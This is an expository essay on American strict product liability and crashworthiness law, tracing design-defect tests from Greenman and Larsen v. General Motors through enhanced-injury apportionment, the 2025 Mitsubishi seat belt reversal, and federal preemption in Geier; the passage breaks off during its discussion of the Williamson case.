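# Crashworthiness and strict product liability: Greenman, Larsen v. General Motors and after

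## Strict liability and the meaning of a defective design

Product liability is the law on when a company must pay for injuries that its goods cause. In the United States it is mostly state law, built up by judges case by case, and judges rebuilt much of it in the 1960s. In 1963 the California Supreme Court held a toolmaker to strict liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for injury caused by a defective product however careful it was. Within a decade a substantial majority of states had adopted the same basic position. In 1968 a federal appeals court held in *Larsen v. General Motors* that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in crashes the carmakers did not cause. That ruling began crashworthiness doctrine, which concerns how well a vehicle protects people once a crash has begun. The court based its ruling on negligence rather than strict liability, and other courts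 later joined the two lines of law. Lawyers now argue over how far either one applies to software and AI systems.

Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The term "defect" is easy to apply to a cracked part. It is much harder to apply when a product was made exactly as its engineers designed it and someone claims that the design itself was wrong, which lawyers call a design defect.

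### From contract to tort

Before strict liability, an injured person had two main ways to sue. The first was negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person had to prove what the manufacturer did wrong, often inside a factory they had never seen. The second was breach of warranty, a promise about goods that is either stated expressly or implied by law. This claim fell under sales law and did not require proof of carelessness. For a long time, courts limited both kinds of claim by requiring privity, a direct contract between the injured person and the seller. Someone who bought a car from a dealer had no contract with the manufacturer, and a passenger had no contract with either the dealer or the manufacturer.

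Courts first dropped the requirement of privity, a contract between the injured person and the manufacturer, in negligence cases. In 1916 the New York Court of Appeals decided the case of Donald MacPherson, whose Buick had collapsed because of a defective wooden wheel. Another company had made the wheel, but Buick could have found the defect by inspecting it. Buick argued that it owed MacPherson no duty because he had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer whose product would be dangerous if carelessly made owes a duty of care to the people it knows will use it, even without a contract, though the injured person still had to prove carelessness.

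Courts took longer to drop the privity requirement in warranty claims. Justice Sullivan (1972), in *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp.*, traced the sequence, from food and drink to products such as hair dye and, by 1958, cinder building blocks. Cars followed in 1960 with *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*. Claus Henningsen had bought a Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, she heard a loud noise, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a wall. The trial judge thought the evidence of negligence too weak to go to a jury, and the sales form limited the buyer's remedy to replacement parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit or require privity, and it held Chrysler to an implied warranty, still reasoning in the terms of sales law.

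Three years later, *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* broke with sales law. William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a power tool that served as saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. In 1957 he was turning a large piece of wood into a chalice when it flew out of the machine and struck him on the forehead. Justice Traynor (1963) summarised expert evidence that the set screws holding the machine together were inadequate, so normal vibration let the tailstock, the part that steadies the far end of the work, move away from the wood. The experts also testified that more secure fastenings existed and would have prevented the accident. Their evidence concerned both design and construction, and Traynor did not separate the two. The jury awarded $65,000 against the manufacturer.

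On appeal the manufacturer argued that Greenman had given written notice of his claim too late, after about ten and a half months. California's sales statute barred a buyer's warranty claim unless he gave notice within a reasonable time. Since nobody could tell whether the jury had relied on negligence or on warranty, the manufacturer said the whole verdict was unsafe. Traynor answered that the notice rule suits merchants who deal with each other, and that an injured consumer has no reason to think of notifying a company he has never dealt with.

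That was enough to uphold the verdict, but Traynor went further. He wrote that a manufacturer is "strictly liable in tort" when it places an article on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and the article "proves to have a defect that causes injury to a human being." The purpose was to make manufacturers bear the costs of injuries from their defective products, instead of the injured people "who are powerless to protect themselves." Traynor thought warranties served this purpose "fitfully at best"; Greenman, for example, could prove an express warranty only because he happened to read the brochure.

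A year later Traynor (1964), in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.*, applied the rule to a six-week-old Ford that had veered off a freeway and hit a light post. An expert attributed the crash to a fault that made the brakes apply themselves. Ford could not avoid liability by blaming a supplier or the dealers who finished preparing its cars. The dealer was strictly liable too, and the disclaimer in its sales contract did not protect it.

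### Section 402A and the three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements: summaries of the common law that bind courts only where they adopt them. Its 1961 draft on strict liability covered only food. The 1962 draft added products for "intimate bodily use", and the 1964 draft, after *Greenman*, reached any product. The final text came out in 1965 as Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under it a seller is liable for physical harm to users or consumers, or to their property, when

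- the seller is in the business of selling such products;
- the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, consumer or property;
- the product reached the user without substantial change, as the seller expected; and
- the product's condition caused the harm.

The seller's having taken "all possible care" is no defence, and neither is the lack of a contract.

The drafters' comments define "unreasonably dangerous" as more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, given what people commonly know about the product. Sugar, for example, does not meet this definition even though it can harm diabetics, because its properties are common knowledge. William Prosser, who led the drafting, explained that the phrase was meant to keep makers of inherently risky products, such as whiskey and cars, from being liable for every injury those products cause.

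Courts came to sort defects into three kinds, and Justice Tobriner (1978) gave an example of each in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, as in the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A design defect is a fault in the plan itself, shared by every unit built to it, as in a paydozer (an earth-moving machine) without rear-view mirrors. A warning defect is a failure to tell users what they need to know, as in a telescope with inadequate instructions for fitting a sun filter.

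A court can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the broken unit with the design drawings or with the next unit off the line. This comparison cannot reveal a design defect, because every unit matches the plan, including the one that injured someone. A jury therefore needs a standard independent of the manufacturer's plans for how safe the design should have been, and most of the argument since 1965 has been about where to find that standard.

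### The California cases

The Restatement's comments offered one possible definition, which courts developed into the consumer-expectations test, under which a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The first serious challenge to the Restatement's wording arose from a bread truck accident. In 1966 a collision forced William Cronin's delivery van into a ditch. An aluminium hasp holding the bread trays broke, and the trays slid forward and threw him through the windshield. His expert found the metal full of holes and cracks, and the jury awarded $45,000. The seller argued that the trial judge should have told the jury that the defect must also have made the van "unreasonably dangerous."

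Sullivan, writing for a unanimous court, rejected the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" for California. Jurors might think the plaintiff had to prove it in addition to a defect. Even read as a single requirement, it made the plaintiff prove an element that "rings of negligence." It also made recovery depend on what consumers expected. If ordinary consumers had come to expect Shopsmiths to throw wood, Sullivan wrote, "another Greenman might be denied recovery." He applied the ruling to design defects as well, partly because lawyers could argue endlessly over whether a part failed because it was badly welded, which is a manufacturing defect, or because it was made of a cheap metal that is hard to weld, which is a design defect.

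That left juries with the word "defect" and no definition. Ray Barker's case gave the court a chance to supply one. Barker was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader, a machine he had little experience with, when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts said the loader needed outriggers (extending arms that steady a machine), a roll bar and seat belts. The maker's experts replied that outriggers would simply have given it the abilities of a crane, and that a seat belt would slow down an operator who needed to get out fast. The jury sided with the maker, ten to two, after an instruction that used the words "unreasonably dangerous."

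Tobriner reversed and gave plaintiffs two alternative ways to prove a design defective. The first was the consumer-expectations test. A design that falls below ordinary expectations is defective, but meeting them is no longer enough to clear it. The second was the risk-utility test, which California courts call risk-benefit, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The jury may consider how grave and how likely the danger is, whether a safer alternative was mechanically feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have brought. Tobriner also shifted the burden of proof. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, because the maker is the one who knows why it chose the design.

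The consumer-expectations test is the easier one for a plaintiff, so lawyers tried to extend it to more cases. Justice Baxter (1994) limited it in *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* A skidding Datsun had hit Terri Soule's Camaro near the left front wheel. The wheel folded backwards, the floor under the pedals crumpled and both her ankles broke. The trial judge let the jury use either test, and the jury awarded her $1.65 million. Baxter held that the judge should not have offered the consumer-expectations test, because a driver has no everyday basis for saying how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision at a disputed speed. The error was harmless, since both sides had argued the case as a technical dispute.

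The test still applies where experience does supply an answer. Baxter wrote that drivers expect a car not to explode at a stoplight or roll over and catch fire in a collision at two miles per hour. In such a case the maker may not defend the design with expert evidence about its trade-offs. The court declined General Motors' request to abolish the test. Under the standard California instruction, set out in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the judge must first decide whether the test applies to the product.

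### A worked example, and two tests that disagree

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company sells 100,000 lathes held together with set screws. Over the life of the machines, the screws slip and injure 40 people, with an average loss of $50,000. A locking clamp would prevent 36 of those injuries, avoiding $1.8 million in losses. It would also pinch fingers, causing 100 minor injuries at $3,000 each, or $0.3 million in total. Whether the clamp is worth adding then depends on what it costs.

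| | Clamp adds $8 per lathe | Clamp adds $18 per lathe |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries prevented | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| New finger injuries | −$0.3 million | −$0.3 million |
| Cost of clamps | −$0.8 million | −$1.8 million |
| Net gain from the safer design | $0.7 million | −$0.3 million |

At $8 the set screws fail the risk-utility test and at $18 they pass, with the break-even point at $15. In real cases, juries hear experts dispute every line of such a table, so the burden of proof matters. If the jury finds $8 and $18 equally likely, the maker loses in California, where it carries the burden, and the plaintiff loses in states where the plaintiff carries it.

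The set screws pass the risk-utility test when the alternative is the $18 clamp. But a jury could still find the lathe defective on consumer expectations alone, because a lathe that throws a block of wood at its user's head during ordinary turning is less safe than almost anyone would expect. According to Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a set of teaching materials, the tests split in this way because the consumer expectations test comes from warranty law and the risk-utility test from negligence.

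A product can also be defective even if it is as safe as a buyer would expect. Tobriner cited *Luque v. McLean* (1972), about a power mower with an unguarded hole. Anyone could see the hole, so the mower was probably about as dangerous as a buyer would expect, yet a jury could still find it defective. Makers of such products could rely on a phrase in *Greenman*, where Traynor had described a defect "of which plaintiff was not aware." The California Supreme Court in *Luque* identified that phrase as the likely source of the idea that plaintiffs must prove they did not know of the defect.

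The choice of test decided *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) in the California Court of Appeal. Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in her four-day-old Tesla Model X with the door open. Her two-year-old climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her. At trial she relied only on the consumer expectations test and gave up risk-utility. The trial judge said she "may be right" that the car was defective but dismissed the claim, and the appeal court agreed. An unexpected injury is not enough to meet the test, because almost every product injury is unexpected. Consumers may well expect that a toddler cannot drive off in a car, but Harcourt could not point to a shared minimum standard for how a car should guard against that kind of misuse. The appeal court noted that courts have allowed the test for grab bars on a bus, a driver's seat that collapsed and, usually, airbags. They have refused it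 for a car roof in a rollover, separating tire treads and a rare reaction to a drug.

### The Third Restatement and the division among states

In 1998 the American Law Institute published a new Restatement devoted to product liability. It kept strict liability for manufacturing defects, but its test for design defects, in section 2(b), differs from those in both section 402A and *Barker*. A design is defective if the seller could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks of harm by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and if omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff has to prove that the maker could feasibly have used a safer design when the product was sold. Consumer expectations are one factor to weigh and no longer a separate test. Greenman, whose experts could describe better fastenings, might well have met this standard. A plaintiff who can show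 only that the machine behaved alarmingly has a harder time, although the new Restatement leaves some room to infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause.

States use different tests for defective design, and lists of which state uses which soon go out of date. In 1994 Baxter listed Hawaii, Ohio and Arizona as recognising, like California, both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test. By then Michigan had adopted a pure negligence theory for product injuries, and Texas had rejected the consumer-expectations test. Texas now requires proof of a safer alternative design by statute, and Iowa's supreme court adopted the standards in section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability in 2002. California still follows *Barker*, including its rule on the burden of proof.

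Arizona has since moved away from California's approach. The driver of a 2019 Toyota 4Runner fell asleep, crossed the center line and hit the vehicle carrying Shawn and Tanya Maywald, who argued that the 4Runner was defective because it had no lane departure warning. In *Maywald v. Toyota Motor Corporation*, Justice Beene (2026) held for a unanimous court that a plaintiff must first prove a defect and then prove that the defect made the product unreasonably dangerous. Sullivan refused to impose this double burden in 1972. The consumer-expectations and risk-utility tests apply only at the second step, and the Maywalds failed at the first. Beene reasoned that a car is safe for normal use if an attentive driver can keep it in its lane, and that sleeping at the wheel is not normal use. California's tests cover foreseeable use as well as intended use, so the same claim would probably have gone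 further there.

The Arizona formula also has problems. The comment that Beene cites to define a "defective condition" already contains the words "unreasonably dangerous", which makes the two elements hard to separate. The Arizona Supreme Court (2026) explained in a summary of the ruling that, at the second step, courts should weigh the risks and benefits of the design the maker chose, and that merely comparing it with a better-equipped product is not enough. Yet two of the seven factors on Beene's list are the availability of safer products and the maker's ability to remove the danger without undue expense. It is difficult to see how a jury could judge either without some alternative in mind.

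### Whether design liability is still strict

The usual criticism is that design liability has become negligence under another name, and the two do resemble each other. In a 1970 negligent-design case about the paydozer without mirrors, the California Supreme Court described reasonable care as a balance of the likelihood and gravity of harm against the burden of the precaution. Those are the main terms of the risk-utility test, and a jury asked whether the lathe company was careless would make the same calculation as in the table above. Michigan openly accepted that the two are equivalent. According to CALI's *Strict Products Liability*, a chapter of an online casebook, much of the law in this area eventually returned to negligence, apart from manufacturing defects, express warranties and some local rules.

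Tobriner had already answered this point in 1978, because a trial lawyers' association had raised it from the plaintiffs' side. His answer was that the jury judges the product, not the maker's conduct, so a company that took every reasonable precaution can still lose if the design is unsafe in hindsight.

That reply matters only if the two questions can have different answers. They can, and *Vandermark* is the clearest example. The jury found that the Ford dealer had not been negligent. Traynor let that finding stand but revived the strict liability claim against the same dealer over the same car. The defect may have been in manufacture or adjustment, but the reasoning also applies to design. A shop that sells a badly designed lathe did not design it and may have had no reason to suspect a flaw, which is a good defence in negligence but not under *Greenman*.

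The gap between strict liability and negligence is narrower in claims against the company that designed the product, and it depends on the state. It still matters in California. The maker carries the burden of proof there, the design can be judged in hindsight, and the consumer-expectations test, when it applies, does not weigh risks against benefits. Most of these differences disappear in states that follow section 2(b), because the plaintiff must prove that the risk was foreseeable and that an alternative design was available. A manufacturer that acted reasonably could rarely lose such a case. For design claims against makers in those states, the criticism that strict liability is really negligence is largely right, and strict liability survives mainly as a rule of evidence. A company's testing programme and its engineers' diligence can defeat a negligence claim, but in a strict liability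 case they are relevant only if they help to show that the design was sound.

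## The duty to design for a crash, and liability for enhanced injury

William Cronin and Terri Soule were hurt in collisions that their vehicles did not cause. Cronin's bread van and Soule's Camaro each failed after the crash had begun, and both plaintiffs still won. In 1966, a carmaker could often defeat such a claim before trial by arguing that it had no duty to design for crashes.

The Eighth Circuit's decision in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968) did more than any other to end that defence. The case arose from a head-on collision in Michigan on 18 February 1964. Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair. The other car hit its left front corner, and the impact drove the steering shaft back into his head. According to Larsen, the shaft was solid and ran without a break from 2.7 inches ahead of the leading surface of the front tires to a point directly in front of the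 driver. In a crash on that corner, he argued, the shaft would take the first force and carry it straight towards the driver's head.

Larsen claimed that a different steering assembly would have prevented some or all of his injuries, not that the shaft caused the crash. Lawyers call an occupant's impact with the inside of the vehicle the "second collision", and the part of an injury that a safer design would have prevented the "enhanced injury". Larsen sued for negligent design, negligent failure to warn and breach of warranty. General Motors asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Judge Nordbye granted it in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), holding that the company had no duty to make a car that would protect Larsen in a head-on collision.

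### The arguments against a duty

General Motors relied chiefly on *Evans v. General Motors*, which the Seventh Circuit had decided by two votes to one in 1966. The driver of a Chevrolet had died when another car struck it from the side. The Chevrolet had an X-shaped frame with no rails around its perimeter, and the plaintiff said that a frame with perimeter rails would have been safer. The majority reasoned that a manufacturer must make a car fit for its intended use, which does not include collisions, even foreseeable ones. On this reasoning, a frame that gives way in a side impact is still fit for that use.

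Two trial judges used this reasoning to reject claims, one over a Corvair that burst into flames on impact and the other over a Chrysler that had allegedly broken in two in a high-speed collision. In *Larsen*, Judge Floyd Gibson accepted that a car need only be fit for its intended use, but he reasoned that people buy cars to drive on public roads, which nobody can do without some risk of being hit. He cited estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time involved in an accident that injures or kills someone. General Motors admitted that accidents were foreseeable, and its own safety engineer had written in 1962 that two-car collisions were common enough that car structures had to be evaluated for them.

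Gibson also cited a 1959 decision of his own court, which had allowed a claim by a passenger who lost the sight of one eye when hard braking threw him against a jagged ashtray. The ashtray had nothing to do with the braking. Gibson described this as a design case, although the rule he quoted from it concerned manufacturing defects. The precedent therefore supports him only if the law treats design and manufacturing defects alike, which he argued it should because either can kill. If a manufacturer can be liable for an injury from a badly made ashtray that did not cause the emergency, it is hard to see why it cannot be liable for one from a badly designed steering shaft.

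The *Evans* majority had also said that requiring cars in which it is safe to collide was a job for legislators. This objection is serious because a jury sees one crash and one injured person, while a design change affects every buyer and may make other crashes worse. Gibson replied that he was applying ordinary negligence law, under which courts already judged the designs of forklifts and chairs. He added that Congress had left common-law claims in place when it provided for federal safety standards in 1966.

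Gibson also did not accept that this duty would require an accident-proof car. Manufacturers did not have to build one, he wrote, or "even one that floats on water," but they had to take reasonable care, given the technology of the time, to avoid exposing people to an unreasonable risk of injury in a collision. Courts would judge that care by the usual negligence test, balancing risk against precaution. The *Evans* majority had excused manufacturers from guarding against obvious dangers, but Larsen alleged a hidden one. Gibson therefore allowed the failure-to-warn claim as well, though he conceded that few people would buy a Corvair sold with a warning about its steering shaft.

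General Motors' last objection was that if a manufacturer was liable only for the extra harm its design caused, working out the extent of that harm would be too difficult. Gibson answered that difficulty was no reason to leave an injured person with nothing, and that juries already divided damages in cases of shared fault and in disputes over the value of land. This was his weakest answer. A jury dividing fault between drivers is judging their conduct, but deciding which injuries Larsen would have suffered in a different Corvair means reconstructing a crash that never happened. Courts were soon arguing about who should have to do this.

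The Eighth Circuit reversed the summary judgment and sent the case back. It had assumed for the appeal that the steering assembly was defective, so the ruling did not establish that the Corvair was badly designed. Gibson relied on negligence and declined to comment on strict liability, because Michigan's courts had applied it to a defective shotgun shell but he did not know whether they would extend it to cars.

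### How the duty joined Section 402A

Courts were divided between *Evans* and *Larsen* for about a decade, and federal judges often had to guess which one a state's courts would follow. The California Supreme Court extended strict liability to crashes in *Cronin* (1972), when it told vehicle manufacturers to treat accidents as a foreseeable part of their products' use. The Eighth Circuit's *Polk v. Ford Motor Company* (1976) explains the connection to Section 402A in more detail.

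In October 1969, Thomas Polk was driving a new Ford Maverick through Kansas City at 45 to 50 miles per hour when a car traveling at 90 to 100 hit it from behind. The Maverick struck a concrete wall, overturned and slid about 100 feet on its roof. Its roof supports collapsed and it caught fire. Polk climbed out through a window with serious burns, and his passenger, Demple Martin, burned to death. The top of the Maverick's fuel tank was also the floor of its trunk. Every other American car of that year, except Ford's cheap compacts, had a separate tank strapped underneath. A jury that had heard both negligence and strict liability theories awarded $200,000 to Polk and $50,000 to the guardian of Martin's children.

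Missouri's supreme court had adopted Section 402A in 1969, quoting *Greenman*. Judge Webster reasoned that this removed the basis for *Evans*. The argument about intended use concerned duty, which a plaintiff must establish in negligence. Under Missouri's strict liability rule, the jury instead decides whether a defect made the car unreasonably dangerous in a use the manufacturer could reasonably have anticipated, which can include misuse. If so, the manufacturer is liable for injuries that the defect caused or made worse, even if something else caused the accident.

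In practice the change was smaller than it sounds. Webster kept a limit based on foresight, and gave the example that a manufacturer is not liable because its car cannot withstand a fall from a cliff. He also approved a strict liability instruction that borrowed the phrase "unreasonable risk" from *Larsen*. The jury still had to judge whether the tank was an acceptable design for the crashes a Maverick was likely to meet. The Seventh Circuit gave up *Evans* itself the following year, in *Huff v. White Motor Corp.*

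### A microbus and a telephone pole

Almost every kind of crash is foreseeable, so if manufacturers must plan for crashes because they are foreseeable, the duty has no obvious limit. The Fourth Circuit addressed this problem in *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk, A.G.* (1974). Terri Dreisonstok was sitting in the middle of the front seat of a 1968 Volkswagen microbus, without a seat belt and with one leg tucked under her. The driver came over a hill at about 40 miles per hour and began to speed up. He took his eyes off the road to find the gear lever, then looked up to see a telephone pole ahead and an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, and chose to hit the pole. The crash trapped Dreisonstok's right leg against the dashboard and seriously injured her ankle and thigh bone.

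The trial judge, sitting without a jury, held that Volkswagen should have provided enough crush space at the front to keep the passenger compartment intact at 40 miles per hour. Judge Russell reversed. He assumed that Virginia would follow *Larsen*, but he based the test on its phrase "unreasonable risk" and treated foreseeability as only one factor. He quoted a law review note's example of a hammer maker, who can foresee bruised thumbs but is not liable for them. A court must also consider the vehicle's purpose, the cost of a safer design, and the severity of the crash.

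Dreisonstok's experts had compared the microbus with a midsized 1966 Ford. They measured more space between the front of the vehicle and its occupants in the Ford and concluded, without running any tests, that she would have escaped injury in it. Russell held that they had chosen the wrong vehicle for comparison. The microbus put its front seats close to the nose to make room for people or cargo in a short, inexpensive vehicle that was easy to manoeuvre, and buyers could see this. He compared it to a convertible, which cannot protect people in a rollover as well as a hardtop does and only has to be about as safe as other convertibles. Volkswagen presented unrebutted evidence that the microbus had at least as much crush space as similar vans.

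The rule leaves room for unusual vehicles, which a standard modelled on the family sedan would not. But if every van on the market has the same dangerous front end, comparing vans with vans will not reveal the problem. Russell partly addressed this problem by saying that a manufacturer must adopt a safer alternative when one is available at no substantial increase in price. He was less careful about what buyers knew. The driver's father had replaced the wrecked microbus with a new one. Russell called this "extremely persuasive evidence" that the father saw no unreasonable risk in the design, but it may show only that he found the vehicle useful.

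Russell also doubted that the design had made Dreisonstok's injuries worse. In government crash research, the average speed of fatal impacts was about 33 miles per hour, so an unbelted passenger who hit a pole at 40 or more would probably have been badly hurt in any vehicle. Even if the microbus had been defective, she would have had trouble showing that the defect added to her injuries.

### Dividing the harm

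In a hypothetical case, a motorist carelessly causes a collision, and another driver suffers $1 million of harm. With a safer steering column in her car, she would have suffered only $300,000 of harm. The carmaker is liable for at most the remaining $700,000, which is the enhanced injury. The motorist is liable for the whole $1 million because his carelessness led to all of it. In *Polk*, the Eighth Circuit likewise held Ford and the speeding driver jointly responsible for the injuries from the fire. If the state allows full recovery from either wrongdoer, the injured driver in the example can collect the $700,000 from the motorist or the carmaker, but the $300,000 only from the motorist. If he has little insurance, most of what she receives may come from the carmaker.

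The injuries in *Polk* were easy to divide because the jury could find that all of them came after the car had stopped and caught fire. In many crashes, several forces combine to cause a single injury, such as a broken neck. Suppose the jury is sure that the steering column made our driver's injury worse but cannot say by how much. The evidence would fit any figure from $100,000 to $900,000.

In *Huddell v. Levin* (1976), the Third Circuit, predicting New Jersey law, placed the burden of that uncertainty on the plaintiff. Benjamin Huddell had run out of gas on a bridge, and another car hit his stationary Chevrolet from behind. His head struck a head restraint with a hard metal edge under its padding, and he died. The court required proof of a safer, practicable design, of the injuries he would have suffered with that design, and of some way to measure how much the actual design had added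 to those injuries. It set aside the verdict against General Motors because there was too little evidence of how he would have fared with a safer restraint. Under this approach, the driver in our example would recover nothing from the carmaker.

The Eighth Circuit took the opposite view in *Mitchell v. Volkswagenwerk* (1982), when it predicted how Minnesota law would treat a passenger left paraplegic after a Volkswagen rolled over and threw him out. The plaintiff must still prove that the defect was a substantial factor in causing harm beyond what the crash alone would probably have done. The defendants must then show how to divide the harm, and if they cannot, each is liable for all of it. Our driver could therefore recover the full $1 million from the carmaker if it cannot show how to divide the harm.

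The Third Restatement follows *Mitchell*. Under section 16, a seller whose defective product substantially increased someone's harm is liable only for the increase, if the evidence allows a court to determine what would have happened without the defect. Otherwise, the seller is liable for the harm from the defect and the other causes together.

The case for *Huddell* is that the carmaker did not cause the first impact and should not pay for injuries that would have happened in a perfectly designed car. A plaintiff who says another design would have been safer should also be able to say what it would have changed. But the plaintiff has already proved that the defect did some damage, and the carmaker has the crash tests and the engineers. California's court gave a similar reason in *Barker* for making the manufacturer justify its design. Neither rule is accurate. If the true figure for our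 driver is $500,000, *Huddell* undercompensates her by that amount and section 16 overcharges the carmaker by as much. It seems better to err against the carmaker, as section 16 does, because the carmaker sold a defective car and the plaintiff may have done nothing wrong. But this depends on juries taking the first step seriously and finding for the carmaker when the injury would have been just as bad without the defect.

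### The Mitsubishi seat belt case

One of the largest verdicts ever returned against a carmaker was recently overturned over the question of what injuries the driver would have suffered anyway, without the alleged defect. Francis Amagasu lost control of his 1992 Mitsubishi 3000GT, which hit three trees and rolled over. He was wearing his seat belt, but the crash left him quadriplegic. The belt had a "rip-stitch" feature, a fold in the webbing held by stitches that tear under load and let the belt lengthen. This reduces the force on the chest in a frontal crash. The Amagasus' lawyers argued that in a rollover the extra length let him be thrown about inside the car.

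In 2023 a Philadelphia jury found Mitsubishi liable for the belt's design and for failing to warn about it. The award included $800 million in punitive damages, and the final judgment came to $1,009,969,395.32. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A paralyzed New Hope man’s $1 billion verdict against Mitsubishi was erased* (2025), Mitsubishi had asked the trial judge to tell jurors to consider what injuries Amagasu would have suffered with a belt that was not defective. The judge refused and told jurors that if the belt was defective when first sold, Mitsubishi was "liable for all the harm caused by the occupant restraint system."

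Pennsylvania's version of crashworthiness doctrine closely follows *Huddell*. The plaintiff must prove three elements:

- the design was defective, and a safer, practicable alternative existed when the manufacturer designed the product;
- what injuries, if any, the plaintiff would have suffered with that alternative;
- what injuries were attributable to the defective design.

On 22 December 2025, in *Amagasu v. Fred Beans Family of Dealerships*, a three-judge panel of the Pennsylvania Superior Court vacated the verdict and ordered a new trial. Judge Olson wrote that the jury needed the crashworthiness instruction because the Amagasus had never argued that a defect caused the crash itself. Judge Olson also wrote that the trial court had "abdicated its duty" to explain the law correctly. The panel did not decide whether the award was excessive.

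The trial judge's wording limited Mitsubishi's liability to harm that the restraint system caused, but it did not require jurors to identify a safer belt or to compare Amagasu's injuries with those he would have had while wearing it. Because the car hit three trees and rolled over, jurors could have believed that the belt failed and still have been unsure whether a better one would have prevented his spinal injury.

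Chip Becker, a lawyer for the Amagasus, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the original instructions followed Pennsylvania Supreme Court precedent, and that the failure-to-warn finding made any error harmless. The second argument has some force on whether a safer belt was practical, since a company can fail to warn of a danger it had no practical way to remove. It is weaker on how much of the paralysis the belt caused, which affects damages on either claim.

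Olson's opinion is non-precedential, so other Pennsylvania courts may find it persuasive but need not follow it. Becker said the couple would pursue the case in the appellate courts. A Pennsylvania Courts list from about 20 February 2026, apparently of requests for the Superior Court to rehear appeals, gave no outcome for *Amagasu*.

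## Lawsuits, federal standards and car safety

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, two years before *Larsen*. The act allowed a federal agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to write safety rules for new vehicles. Both regulators and juries could then judge a part such as a steering column or seat belt, regulators before the car went on sale and juries after a crash. When they disagreed, courts had to decide whose judgment prevailed.

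### What a federal standard does to a lawsuit

A federal safety standard is a minimum performance rule that typically sets a test a part has to pass and leaves the design to the manufacturer. Under the Act's preemption clause, a state may not have its own "safety standard" for an aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two standards are identical. Under the savings clause, compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law."

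General Motors argued in *Larsen* that safety requirements for car design should come from the Act. The Eighth Circuit replied by quoting the savings clause, and it read the Act as an addition to the common law of negligence and product liability. The clause was easy to apply here because Larsen's 1963 Corvair was older than any standard issued under the Act, so a verdict for him could not contradict one.

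With later cars, it matters a lot whether the manufacturer met the standard. The Eighth Circuit noted that violating a federal standard might be negligence per se, which means the violation itself counts as carelessness. The injured person would still have to show that the violation caused the injury.

A manufacturer that met the standard can use this as evidence that its design was sound, but a jury may decide that the federal minimum was too low. This is the position in the Third Restatement, but some states give compliance more weight. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if it met a mandatory federal standard covering the risk, and the plaintiff then has to show that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer misled the regulator.

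Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, helps a carmaker much more than evidence of compliance does. According to a Restatement comment quoted by Barney (2005), it "nullifies otherwise operational state law", so a judge can dismiss the claim without considering whether the design was good. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that injury claims can sometimes be preempted despite the savings clause, which seems to rule this out.

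### Airbags and rear seat belts

Alexis Geier was badly hurt in a 1987 Honda Accord that had no driver's airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving it out. At the time, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 required carmakers to start fitting passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. Carmakers could choose between airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices, but a verdict for Geier would in effect have required airbags.

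In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), Justice Breyer held that the preemption clause did not cover injury claims. The savings clause makes sense only if some common-law claims survive, so he concluded that a "safety standard" in the Act could not include a jury's verdict. But he also held that the savings clause only stops a manufacturer from arguing that compliance with a federal standard automatically protects it from liability. The clause does not save a claim that actually conflicts with a federal rule, as he found Geier's did.

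He based this on the history of the standard. The Department of Transportation had required manual belts in 1967, but many people did not wear them. It then turned to passive restraints and approved ignition interlocks, which stopped a car from starting until the occupant buckled up. The public disliked interlocks so much that Congress stopped the department from letting carmakers use them to meet the standard. When the department returned to passive restraints in 1984, it deliberately sought a mix of devices and phased them in, starting with 10 percent of each maker's new cars. It feared another public backlash if it required airbags in every car. It also worried that airbags could injure children, that owners would not pay to replace them, and that carmakers would stop looking for something cheaper and safer.

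The U.S. Supreme Court divided five to four. The majority was reasonable to protect the department's plan to introduce airbags gradually, because juries that required them in every car would have defeated it. The worry about children also proved justified, because early airbags killed more than a hundred of them in the 1990s and 2000s. But the decision left people like Geier without a claim because of a policy that the standard did not spell out.

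Several courts then read *Geier* to mean that a manufacturer could not be sued for choosing any option that a standard allowed. In 2002, the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan was in a head-on crash. Thanh Williamson, who was wearing a lap belt in a rear aisle seat, died, while Delbert and Alexa Williamson, who had lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. A version of Standard 208 later than the one in *Geier* required shoulder belts in rear seats next to the doors, but let manufacturers choose either kind of belt for seats further in. California's courts followed the broad reading of *Geier* and dismissed the family's claim.

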